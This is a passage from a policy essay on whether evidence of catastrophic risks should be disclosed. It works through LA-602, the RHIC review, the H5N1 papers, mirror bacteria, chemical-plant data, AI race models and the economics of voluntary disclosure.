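2. Competence means knowing what is good for the community, sincerely wanting to bring it about, and knowing which means will work.
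3. On a matter like nuclear strategy, most citizens fall short, while a small and carefully trained group need not.
4. So that group should decide.

One argument for official secrecy is that voters can't judge some technical questions. The public doesn't vote on the dose of a medicine, and a voter with a job and children can't be expected to master weapons physics. If voters couldn't use the evidence anyway, they lose little when officials keep it secret. Dahl took this argument seriously, partly because he thought Americans had in practice already left nuclear strategy to a small group of guardians.

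His main reply, to premise 3, was that choosing a nuclear strategy means deciding how many lives to risk and for what, and that a physicist or general has no special expertise in that. He also doubted that the guardians were as competent about means as they seemed. Experts are specialists, and someone who can calculate a bomb's yield may be a poor judge of what the Soviet leadership will do. Much of nuclear strategy rested on guesses about a kind of war that nobody had fought. Citizens also could not count on the guardians to stay virtuous once they held power.

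Dahl accepted that citizens may delegate decisions to experts, as patients do with doctors. But people who live under guardians have given up the kind of control that lets a patient change doctors. He wanted to make citizens more competent instead, for instance by having a randomly chosen group study an issue at length with expert help.

Secrecy makes premise 3 truer. Shapin quotes Dahl's 1953 remark that "elite rule is an inevitable by-product of secrecy", because the people who influence policy can hardly outnumber those who have the information to act. Howard Morland, a journalist who published an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, wrote that an electorate without knowledge can at best choose "a wise dictator" every few years.

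Dahl's reply is strong when a decision depends on values and weaker when it depends on physics. A vote could not have settled whether nitrogen burns in a nuclear explosion, but voters could reasonably have wanted a say in how small the chance had to be before anyone ran the test.

### Who knew that the atmosphere might ignite

In the summer of 1942, a group of physicists led by Oppenheimer and Edward Teller was studying what would become the hydrogen bomb. Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth, perhaps hot enough to start nuclear fusion in the surrounding air or water. The reaction might then spread around the world. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

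The group's further calculations persuaded Teller and the others that a runaway reaction was impossible. Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, never took the danger seriously. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

Ord credits the scientists with checking whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but notes that wartime secrecy ruled out external review and that they had a motive to find the bomb safe. He thinks a handful of scientists arguably had no right to decide for the rest of humanity whether they had checked carefully enough. By July 1945, people at the test site knew of the risk well enough to joke about it. Hardly anyone outside the project could have known, since few elected officials had even heard of the bomb. Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear planner, later found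 no evidence that the scientists had raised the question with civilian leaders.

Hitler heard of a related danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain whether a fission reaction could be controlled, and that Hitler disliked the idea that the Earth might become a glowing star under his rule.

Expert confidence was unreliable. Before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 5 megatons. The explosion was three times as large because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Ord notes that scientists had spent longer on this calculation than on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and that they knew more about fusion by then. He suggests that even in wartime, a second team could have worked independently on the ignition question,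 and a "red team" could have made the best case against going ahead.

### What LA-602 calculated

The surviving report on the question is LA-602, which Teller wrote with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. It is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first atomic test, so nobody relied on it when deciding to go ahead.

For a nuclear fire to spread, each newly heated region of air has to gain energy from fusion faster than it loses it. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* uses assumptions that make this as easy as possible. It treats nitrogen nuclei as fusing about as readily as their size would allow, uses a high figure for the energy of each fusion, and assumes that all of this energy stays in the air nearby. The main loss comes from hot electrons, which give off radiation as they pass nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes.

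The authors called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It was enormous at lower temperatures but fell as the air got hotter, to only about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees. This was the one result they found disquieting.

A bomb would still have to heat enough air to that temperature. The calculation used a sphere 57 metres in radius, because in a smaller volume the particles from each fusion would escape before passing on their energy. Heating that sphere would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material even if no energy were lost, and at least 99% was expected to be lost. The first test bomb fell short by a factor of roughly 100 million. Electrons would also pass energy to light, adding to the losses. The figure of 1.6, which a newspaper would have printed, therefore greatly understates the real margin.

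"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nuclear reaction to spread through the air, but left open a distant possibility of some less simple kind of burning. It warned that even a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might cause worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. It called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. The report circulated at Los Alamos and stayed classified until 1973, according to Nautilus.

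### What the RHIC review calculated

Brookhaven responded to the strangelet story by asking four physicists, including Wilczek, for a review. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on the law of collider risks, dates their report to September 28, 1999. Brookhaven issued a statement on it eight days later, and anyone could read it online. The collider had not yet begun experiments, and a delay could have helped CERN, the rival laboratory in Europe.

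In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three ways the collider might destroy the world. One was by creating a black hole, but they estimated that gravity inside a collision would be only 10^-22 of the strength needed to trap light. Another was by tipping empty space into a different state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Cosmic rays have caused about 10^47 comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11. Since none of the natural collisions had destroyed anything, they put the chance of such a disaster below 2 × 10^-36.

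Most of the report was about strangelets. The physicists gave theoretical reasons for thinking each necessary condition unlikely. They also pointed to the Moon, where iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit the surface about 10^28 times over 5 billion years without turning it into strange matter.

They concluded that compelling arguments "firmly excluded" all three disasters and that there was no reason to delay. They declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable or to weigh the probability of disaster against its severity.

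### Did secrecy make LA-602 more honest?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on risks to human survival, compared the two reports in a June 2008 blog post, *LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*. He thought that the Los Alamos physicists were trying to find out whether the atmosphere would burn, while the RHIC physicists were writing to reassure. In his view, scientists could no longer publicly admit any doubt, because opponents would use it to cut off their funding, and a field that has to debate how much risk its work is worth has already lost. He concluded that an honest assessment of a human-caused catastrophic risk now required a classified project, a report written only for scientists, and a fifty-year wait before the public could read it.

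The RHIC report gives him some support. Its non-technical summary states the bound of 2 × 10^-36 as though it applied to RHIC, but the calculation was for iron nuclei, and RHIC collides gold. The bound for gold, which appears deep in the report, is 2 × 10^-26. That is still tiny, but it is 10 billion times weaker, and most readers would have seen only the stronger bound.

Elsewhere in the public report, Jaffe and colleagues were quite frank. They explained that a critic could get around their argument from the Moon by assuming that only gold collisions at RHIC's energies produce strangelets and that these are created at rest. They thought this far-fetched but conceded that, on those assumptions, the Moon "provides no useful limit". Yudkowsky also misquoted LA-602 as admitting a "distinct possibility" of some other kind of burning, when the word in LA-602 is "distant", a much smaller admission.

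Readers of his post raised several objections.

- One suggested that the Los Alamos authors could afford to be frank because a military project would be funded whatever they wrote. If so, secure funding may explain the difference better than secrecy does.
- The same reader thought the plan politically harder than openness, since taxpayers would have to accept the risk of the research and also agree never to hear about it.
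- Another pointed out that a secret assessment can't help society decide which risks to take. A committee would have to decide in secret as well, which is hard to justify for a particle collider.
- That reader also doubted that physicists who had spent years getting a collider built would judge it fairly, even in private.

Teller's own writing supports the last objection. In October 1945, Teller, who badly wanted to build a hydrogen bomb, wrote privately to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of one igniting the atmosphere. The letter ended up in the files of the government's scientific advisers. Ten months later, he put his name to a technical report for colleagues that described ignition as a distant possibility and called for more research. The public could read neither document, so the difference probably had more to do with whom he was trying to persuade than with secrecy.

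The timing of LA-602 weakens the comparison further. LA-602 assessed a danger after several bombs had exploded without igniting the atmosphere, while the RHIC physicists were deciding whether a machine could start. The RHIC team could also point to billions of years of natural collisions, so some of its greater confidence was justified.

Publication did expose the report to criticism that LA-602 could not get. Within a year, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) described ways the cosmic-ray arguments could fail, some of which nobody had considered before. It did not refute the theoretical case against strangelets. Publication also lets anyone check the report's arithmetic. Its formula and inputs for black holes yield about 3 × 10^-33, so the published figure of 10^-22 is too high by a factor of tens of billions, though the error is on the side of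 caution.

The further work that LA-602 recommended also seems to have been done only after the issue became public. In 1975, two years after the report was declassified, the physicist H. C. Dudley warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and he asked for new computer calculations. Other physicists ridiculed him, but his article appears to have prompted a study at the Livermore weapons laboratory. The study, published in 1979, ruled out a spreading explosion in the air or the sea under any circumstances. Igniting the oceans would require a 20-million-megaton bomb and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the water contains.

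### Hiding the hazard or only the details

The danger of informing an enemy usually justifies hiding only details, such as how a filter fails. It justifies hiding the hazard itself when mentioning it would reveal a secret technology. In 1942, asking publicly whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere would have revealed the bomb project. That reason for secrecy ended with Hiroshima, and Bethe discussed the question openly in the *Bulletin* in March 1946. The physics of fusion in LA-602 might have needed protection for longer.

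Fear of public panic, by contrast, is a reason to hide the hazard itself, since the technical details alone are unlikely to make people flee. If officials have good evidence that a sudden announcement would kill people, they can justify silence for as long as they need to prepare a better one. After that, they would have to defend keeping the public ignorant in order to keep it calm, a policy that fails Kant's publicity test.

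The lack of a probability estimate justifies at most a short delay in disclosure while someone works out the odds. It does not justify hiding the hazard or the details.

Guardianship, the view that experts should decide on the public's behalf, would justify hiding evidence about catastrophic risks, but it would also justify secrecy about almost any difficult public question. Someone who accepts it for pathogens needs to explain why voters should know about pensions or war.

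The argument from candour supports keeping drafts and reviewers' discussions private, but the public can still know that a review is under way and when it will be published. Yudkowsky's conditions go much further, since classifying a whole project would also hide its hazards. Two reports written half a century apart for different purposes are weak evidence for classifying so much. A laboratory could get most of the benefit of secrecy by giving its reviewers secure funding and no stake in the answer.

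## The case for warning the public but restricting the details

Under limited disclosure, the pathogen laboratory would publish its risk estimate and name the outsiders who checked it, but only regulators or vetted experts would see the appendix on how the filter fails.

Warning the public while restricting the details is probably an easy compromise for the laboratory. It is harder when the warning itself helps an attacker, when too many people need the details for anyone to vet them all, or when the holder of the information has its own reasons for calling a detail dangerous.

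### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom catalogued ways that true information can do harm. A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* needs only a general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, because a capable developer can work out the rest. An *attention hazard* can come from information that is already public, because discussing the worst of the many ways to do harm narrows an attacker's search.

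Restricting the details addresses data hazards, but a public warning can still spread a dangerous idea or draw attention to it. Silence carries a similar risk, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable, as Soviet readers did when a sentence was removed from the Smyth Report.

Bostrom's categories of information hazard imply that anyone who defends warning the public but restricting the details has to believe that most of the harm would come from the data and that the warning alone would add little harm. Bostrom did not argue for this position himself. He left the policy question open, and he thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist.

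### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

Computer-security experts often say there is no security through obscurity, while a wartime slogan held that loose lips sink ships. The legal scholar Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argued that each slogan is right under different conditions, depending on how much publication would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

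| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Much help to defenders | Publish, as open-source programmers do | Share among trusted defenders |
| Little help to defenders | Publication hardly matters | Keep secret, as armies do |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but once others know where the pit is, they walk around it. A hacker can easily probe a firewall thousands of times and tell other hackers what worked, so hiding a software flaw gives little protection. Publication helps defenders most when many scattered people have to act, nobody can warn them without also informing attackers, and nobody has the authority to order a repair.

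Someone could apply the model to the laboratory's study as follows.

1. Divide the evidence into the risk estimate, the fault in the filter, and the method for growing the pathogen.
2. Ask what an attacker would gain from knowing about the fault. A break-in is costly and probably ends in arrest, so a saboteur can't find the fault by trial and error. Publishing it would help a lot.
3. Ask what defenders would gain. If twenty known laboratories use the filter, a regulator can order them all to replace it, and publication adds little. If thousands of hospitals bought it second-hand, a public notice may be the only way to reach them.
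4. Place the fault in the table. With twenty known laboratories, it belongs among the things to share with trusted defenders.
5. Do the same for the other evidence. The estimate tells a saboteur little and lets neighbours move away or demand repairs, so the laboratory should publish it. The growing method would help an attacker and do nothing for the neighbours, so it should stay secret.
6. Ask again once the laboratories have replaced the filter, because the fault is then useless to a saboteur.

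The fourth step depends heavily on how quickly the regulator acts. Suppose the fault accounts for 40 of the laboratory's 100 expected deaths a year, and publishing it would double the total risk until someone replaces the filter. If the outcry forces a replacement within three months, publication leads to 50 expected deaths before the repair and 165 over the rest of a three-year period, or 215 in all. If only the regulator is told, the total is 200 if it gets the filter replaced in six months and 300 if it does nothing. Restricting the details leads to fewer expected deaths than publishing them only if the regulator gets the repair done in less than about ten and a half months, so the neighbours have good reason to insist on a deadline.

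Some evidence from software suggests that restricting details mostly delays attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws that had gone through limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner and reach more of the possible targets, but did not change their total volume.

A software company can use the extra time before publication to write a patch. Patches are often quick to write, spread easily and remove the flaw completely. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn that other fields may have nothing comparable. For example, there is still no vaccine against HIV, and nobody can cheaply protect every part of an oil facility from drones. Where no good defence exists, publication mainly helps attackers, especially those who are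 skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

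The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. This was almost exactly limited disclosure, though the board could not enforce it. *Science* said its response would depend on whether the government set up a way to give the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

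The government never got such a system working. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, a group of mostly flu experts concluded that full publication after a delay would be better. People watching for outbreaks might need to recognise dangerous changes in the virus, and many of them worked in countries far from either laboratory. The participants saw no practical way to decide who should hold the details, who should qualify to see them, and what would happen if a recipient passed them on.

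At the end of March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. It thought the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and Fouchier had made clear that his airborne virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports suggested. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence.

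Nobody is known to have misused either paper. That is weak evidence that publication was safe, since very few people would have both the skill and the wish to misuse them, and a single success could do enormous harm. The dispute is better evidence of how difficult limited disclosure is. In Swire's terms, the details might have greatly helped both attackers and defenders, so the natural answer was to share them only with trusted defenders. But the defenders were spread across the world, and nobody had set up a way to reach them before the papers were written.

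### The warning about mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria would consist of molecules that are mirror images of the ones in natural life. Nobody can make them yet. In December 2024, Adamala and 37 co-authors warned in the *Science* article *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such bacteria. The organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might also fail to control them, so the infections could be lethal and spread very widely. According to the article, making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would need a large investment.

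The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria went public mainly because the people most likely to create them were well-meaning researchers. Kate Adamala, one of the group, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. If the group had kept quiet, other laboratories might have continued without knowing of the danger. Because the warning came about ten years before anyone was expected to be able to make mirror bacteria, scientists and funders could agree on limits before many careers depended on the work. The group recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, some of which might make good drugs.

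The warning was an idea hazard because it alerted any would-be attacker to a new way to cause mass death. But an attacker couldn't act on it for years, while defenders could act immediately by not building what it described. In the H5N1 case, by contrast, researchers had finished the dangerous work before the debate over disclosure began.

A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the warning. Other scientists needed more than a summary to check such an alarming claim. This is a general difficulty for limited disclosure, because the public has to take on trust whatever evidence a government or developer withholds.

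In 2025 scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a moratorium on creating mirror organisms. Much of the disagreement shifted to whether to limit earlier steps, such as building mirror versions of the machinery that makes proteins. Some chemists thought limits on that work would block useful medicines to prevent a very remote risk. So far scientists have given up little by not building a mirror organism, because they couldn't have built one anyway, and it isn't yet known whether the warning would stop them if they could.

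### Worst-case data from chemical plants

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people, most of whom had no idea what the plant contained. The US Congress responded in 1986 with a law giving the public a right to know about stored chemicals. In 1990 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to require risk management plans from plants holding large amounts of the most dangerous ones. Each plan had to state how far a toxic cloud or an explosion could reach in the worst case and how many people lived within that distance.

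The plans were due in June 1999, and the EPA had intended to put them online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a terrorist could use a national database to find the plants where an attack would kill the most people. That August, Congress passed a law that exempted the worst-case data from freedom of information requests and told the government to write rules for access. Under the rules issued in 2000, anyone can show identification at a federal reading room and read the worst-case data for up to ten plants a month, wherever the plants are, plus the data for plants that threaten the area where the reader lives or works. Readers may take notes but may not make copies.

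Here, unlike in the laboratory's case, an attacker would want to know how grave the hazard was. The officials restricted comparison between plants, because a neighbour needs the figure for only one plant, while a terrorist choosing a target wants to rank thousands. The rule is clever, but a neighbour who must travel to a reading room may never bother. The worst-case figures are also easy to misread, because the wind would carry a gas cloud over only part of the circle around a plant.

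Dangers of this kind can sometimes be removed, which leaves less to hide. A 2006 survey by Paul Orum for the Center for American Progress found 284 facilities that had switched to safer chemicals or processes, often at modest cost, but it could not show how much of this was due to disclosure. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), however, report in *Is this Paper Dangerous?* that published government audits of weak defences at nuclear power plants played a key role in overcoming the industry's resistance to stricter security. They argue that exposing a weakness can make a target safer if its owner would otherwise leave it poorly defended.

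The argument over chemical plants resumed in 2024. In March the EPA issued a rule requiring plants to give some safety information to people within six miles who ask for it, and it put other parts of the plans in a public online tool. The tool left out the worst-case data, but industry groups still saw a security risk. After the change of administration, the EPA said in March 2025 that it would reconsider the rule, and it took the tool offline in April. Both sides accept some restrictions, but they disagree about whether a plant's accident history and list of chemicals are a warning to its neighbours or a help to an attacker.

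### What rivals learn

A developer that wishes no one harm may still become more dangerous after learning how far ahead of or behind its competitors it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) studies this with a mathematical model of teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is its capability minus *s*. The team with the most progress wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The enmity, *e*, measures how much a team hates to lose. At *e* = 0 a team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and at *e* = 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster.

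Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by a gap *d*. If the leader is too careful, the other team will cut its own safety and overtake. The highest safety level *s* the leader can choose without being overtaken is *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, *s* is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With a gap of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

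The surprising result was that knowing more about capabilities often makes the race more dangerous. For two completely hostile teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own. It is 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know everything. A team that doesn't know any capabilities gains little by cutting safety slightly, because doing so probably won't change who wins. But if two teams know they are equally capable, each can expect to win by cutting safety slightly more than the other.

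In that model the team with the most progress always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager instead assumed in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that a lead improves a team's chances without guaranteeing victory. They found that revealing capabilities leads rivals to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but to cut more corners if they learn that they are close. Openness is therefore riskiest when the race is close and a small lead is likely to decide it.

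Information about danger works differently. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, everyone already knows how dangerous the technology is. Suppose instead that both teams believe the chance of disaster is half what it really is. With the same gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the trailing team would accept any loss of safety to win. The leader would have to cut *s* to 0.2, and the true chance of disaster would be 80%. Publishing the correct figure would bring it back to 60%. But if the teams were completely hostile, the chance of disaster would be 80% with or without publication, because neither team would think a disaster worse than losing.

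These models support telling rivals about the danger and being careful about revealing who is ahead. They are very simple and leave out regulators and voters, who might slow the race once they knew about it. The two kinds of information can also be hard to separate. A score for how well an AI system carries out cyberattacks is evidence of both danger and capability. A developer could announce only that a system had passed a danger threshold, but a rival would still learn something from that.

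### Who decides what counts as a dangerous detail

The main objection to limited disclosure is that whoever decides what is too dangerous to publish can use that power to hide embarrassing information. For example, details of a fault in a laboratory's filter would help a saboteur, but they would also make the managers look careless. The managers could withhold the details to protect their reputations and claim they were preventing sabotage.

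Bostrom spent most of his paper on the harms of information, but he also warned that restrictions on it have often served special interests. He quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who thought that many insiders got their power chiefly from access to classified information. In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire (2006) distinguished an organisation's security motive for secrecy from its competitive motive to outdo its rivals. Keeping a single document secret can serve both motives. In his 2001 draft, Swire also argued that government agencies have strong incentives to keep too much secret because they face no market test.

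Labels for sensitive information seem to multiply. Shapiro and Siegel found more than a hundred categories of "sensitive but unclassified" information in the US government. Of the 186 homeland security officials they surveyed, 67% said the use of such labels had increased since 2000, and only five said it had decreased. The officials also believed the threat of terrorism had grown, so the increase doesn't show that they were hiding mistakes, but it is hard to believe that every new label was necessary.

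Telling a regulator about a problem in confidence can also weaken the pressure to fix it. Shapiro and Siegel cite a congressional study which found that legal protection from liability makes companies readier to disclose their weaknesses to the government but less likely to repair them. Confidential incident reports on AI carry a similar risk.

One proposed remedy is *tiered access*, which gives each audience the parts of the evidence it can use. The laboratory might divide access as follows:

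| Audience | What it sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The risk estimate, how uncertain it is, who checked it, and a list of what is being withheld and why | At once |
| Local hospitals and emergency services | The symptoms, the treatment and the evacuation plan | At once |
| Other laboratories with the same filter | The fault and how to repair it | As soon as the regulator has identified them |
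| Regulator and vetted reviewers | The whole study | At once |
| Public | The fault in the filter | After the repair, or after ten months at the latest |

The list of withheld items matters most for catching abuse. Neighbours who know that the managers are withholding details of "a fault in the containment system" can ask whether anyone has repaired it.

Tiered disclosure fails when outsiders can recreate the withheld material. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a system that writes text, and held back the larger versions for fear of misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that withholding was futile. The approach still has support in AI policy. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that progress in estimating catastrophic AI risks will depend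 partly on "transparent and tiered disclosure", combined with independent evaluation.

Time limits can stop secrets from outlasting the reason for them. Swire proposed an expiry date for laws requiring companies to report data breaches, so that legislators would have to look at the evidence again. Secrecy could have an expiry date too. The 1999 chemical law began with a one-year exemption, but the access rules that followed have lasted for decades. It would be better to publish the evidence automatically when the period ends, unless the holder persuades someone independent to extend it. The laboratory would probably get an extension for its growing method every time, but it should never need one for its risk estimate.

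Outside review is the most direct answer to the objection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends "trust but verify", with third-party evaluations and protection for whistleblowers. A reviewer has to see all the details and be free to say publicly that the holder is hiding something without good reason. Reviewers may not have that freedom, because AI companies often control what outside evaluators may publish.

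Even a board of outsiders may depend on the people it is judging. The National Institutes of Health had funded both H5N1 experiments and provided the staff for the biosecurity board. Michael Osterholm, one of the six members who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that officials had designed the agenda and chosen the speakers for the March meeting to produce the result they got. He was objecting to pressure to publish, but a funder could steer a board towards secrecy in the same way.

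The reviewers could still deliberate in private. Bostrom cites a study which found that publishing detailed transcripts seemed to discourage dissent on the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. Instead of transcripts, the reviewers could publish their ruling, their reasons and any dissenting opinions. They should also be able to choose which files to inspect, because managers who want to hide an embarrassing fault may leave out the files that reveal it.

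## The case for leaving disclosure to developers

Under this position, the pathogen laboratory would decide what to publish. Its managers know the filters, the staff and the pathogen better than any official, so they can judge which facts matter. Clients, investors and insurers can ask for the risk estimate and stop dealing with the laboratory if the managers refuse. If the pathogen escapes, the victims can sue, which gives the managers a reason to be careful. A laboratory that has to publish whatever it finds might also decide not to commission a risk study.

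Governments took roughly this position on AI at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies promised to publish *safety frameworks*, documents setting out how they would decide whether a model was too dangerous to train or release. The promise had no legal force, and neither does the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026. But at least one large developer no longer defends this position in public. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules that same month, according to Reuters. A company may want such rules partly because one federal law might replace stricter state laws.

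### How silence can give a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that even a selfish company may publish bad news about its product, because buyers will assume something worse if it keeps quiet. Economists call this *unraveling*.

Suppose a product comes in five equally common kinds, which do expected damage of $0, $10, $20, $30 and $40 to the buyer. Each company knows its own product's figure and can prove it for free. Buyers know how common each kind is but can't tell which is which, so they assume a silent company's product does the average damage of all silent companies' products. A company discloses whenever its figure is below that average.

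| Companies still silent | Damage buyers expect from a silent company | Companies that then disclose |
|---|---|---|
| $0, $10, $20, $30, $40 | $20 | $0 and $10 |
| $20, $30, $40 | $30 | $20 |
| $30, $40 | $35 | $30 |
| $40 | $40 | None |

The company at $40 gains nothing by either disclosing or keeping quiet. Buyers now know what its silence means, so they are fully informed without any law requiring disclosure.

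This happens only if every company holds evidence, buyers know that it does, and proof is cheap and believable. Buyers also have to notice when a company discloses nothing and assume the worst. In the model in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, even a small share of buyers who treat every product as safe raises the profits of safer and less safe companies alike and gives them less reason to disclose.

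### When some companies have no evidence

Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, worked out in 1985 what happens when some companies have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. Suppose half the companies in the example have never tested their products, which do $20 of damage on average, like the rest. The companies that tested and found $0, $10 or $20 of damage disclose their results, and the ones that found $30 or $40 keep quiet.

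Silent companies are now a mixture. The untested half of the market has an average of $20. Another fifth of the market (two-fifths of the half that tested) is hiding an average of $35. So buyers should expect a silent company's product to do this much damage:

(0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 35) / 0.7 ≈ $24.30

The company whose product does $20 of damage still does better by disclosing. The companies at $30 and $40 do better by keeping quiet, because buyers think their products are safer than they are. The untested companies bear part of the cost, because buyers expect $24.30 of damage from their products, which do $20 on average.

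A small share of untested companies is enough to stop the unraveling. In this example, the company at $30 stays quiet as long as more than one company in six has no evidence, and the company at $40 never has a reason to disclose. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes companies with bad news as riding "on the coattails" of companies that know nothing.

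If an AI developer publishes nothing about whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, its customers usually can't tell whether the developer found that the model could or never checked.

### Catastrophes and the limits of liability

Unraveling also depends on the buyer being the one who gets hurt. The pathogen laboratory's clients might be drug companies a thousand miles away. If they learned that the chance of a release was 1 in 1,000 a year, some would leave to protect their reputations, but others would stay because the laboratory was cheap. The neighbours would care far more, but they aren't clients, so they have no business to withdraw.

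Defenders of this position rely on liability to protect people like the neighbours. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for whatever harm its product does, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, requiring disclosure then makes no difference, because buyers don't need to know the risk if they know they will be compensated, and the company includes the expected cost of harm in its price. Under a *negligence* rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Careful companies then pay nothing, buyers bear the remaining harm, and disclosure matters as much as it would without liability.

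The result for strict liability depends on whether the company can pay. Suppose the courts value each death at $10 million. A release that kills 100,000 people would cost $1 trillion, and if the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected cost is $1 billion a year. But a laboratory worth $2 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected cost is only $2 million a year. Its managers would have no financial reason to spend $5 million a year to eliminate the risk. After a release, each victim's family would get at most $20,000. Shavell named this the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 article, and it is most severe for the largest disasters. No one would be left to sue after a disaster that killed everyone, which physicists feared the first atomic test might do.

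Compulsory insurance might help, because an insurer with a lot to lose would want to inspect the laboratory and read its study. But insurers limit how much they will cover. When American utilities considered building nuclear reactors in the 1950s, private insurers would cover only $60 million per accident. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability at $560 million and had the government pay most of it.

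Claims about catastrophic risk are also hard to check. A laboratory will probably go decades without a release whether its yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, so a client who looks only at its record can't tell whether the figure it reports is honest. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a company can prove its figure, for example by having a reputable outsider vouch for the tests. A laboratory that refuses to let outsiders see its study has no such proof.

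Victims have a similar difficulty in court. They would have to show that the pathogen came from this laboratory and not from an animal or another laboratory, and much of the evidence would be in the laboratory's own files. Liability can even discourage disclosure, because victims' lawyers could use a published estimate of 1 in 1,000 against the laboratory. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* concludes that, for consumer goods, the choice between requiring disclosure and relying on lawsuits depends partly on whether the company faces substantial liability for the harm.

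### Would a duty to disclose stop companies from looking?

The best economic argument against mandatory disclosure is that it may leave everyone with less evidence, because a company that can withhold bad results has less to fear from testing. Polinsky and Shavell use an example to show how mandatory disclosure could make the public worse off.

A product costs nothing to make. Nine in ten people value it at $5 and the rest at $7. It has a 25% chance of being the safer kind, which does $4 of harm to each buyer, and a 75% chance of being the more dangerous kind, which does $6. The company isn't liable for the harm. Testing costs some companies 20 cents per potential customer and others $1.

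1. Suppose the law requires companies to disclose their test results. Buyers expect $5.50 of harm from an untested product, so only the keenest tenth will buy it. The company charges them $1.50 and makes 15 cents per potential customer.
2. If the company tests and finds the safer kind, it can sell to everyone at $1. If it finds the dangerous kind, it has to say so, and it sells to the keenest tenth at $1. On average it makes 32.5 cents before paying for the test.
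3. Testing therefore brings in an extra 17.5 cents and costs at least 20, so nobody tests.
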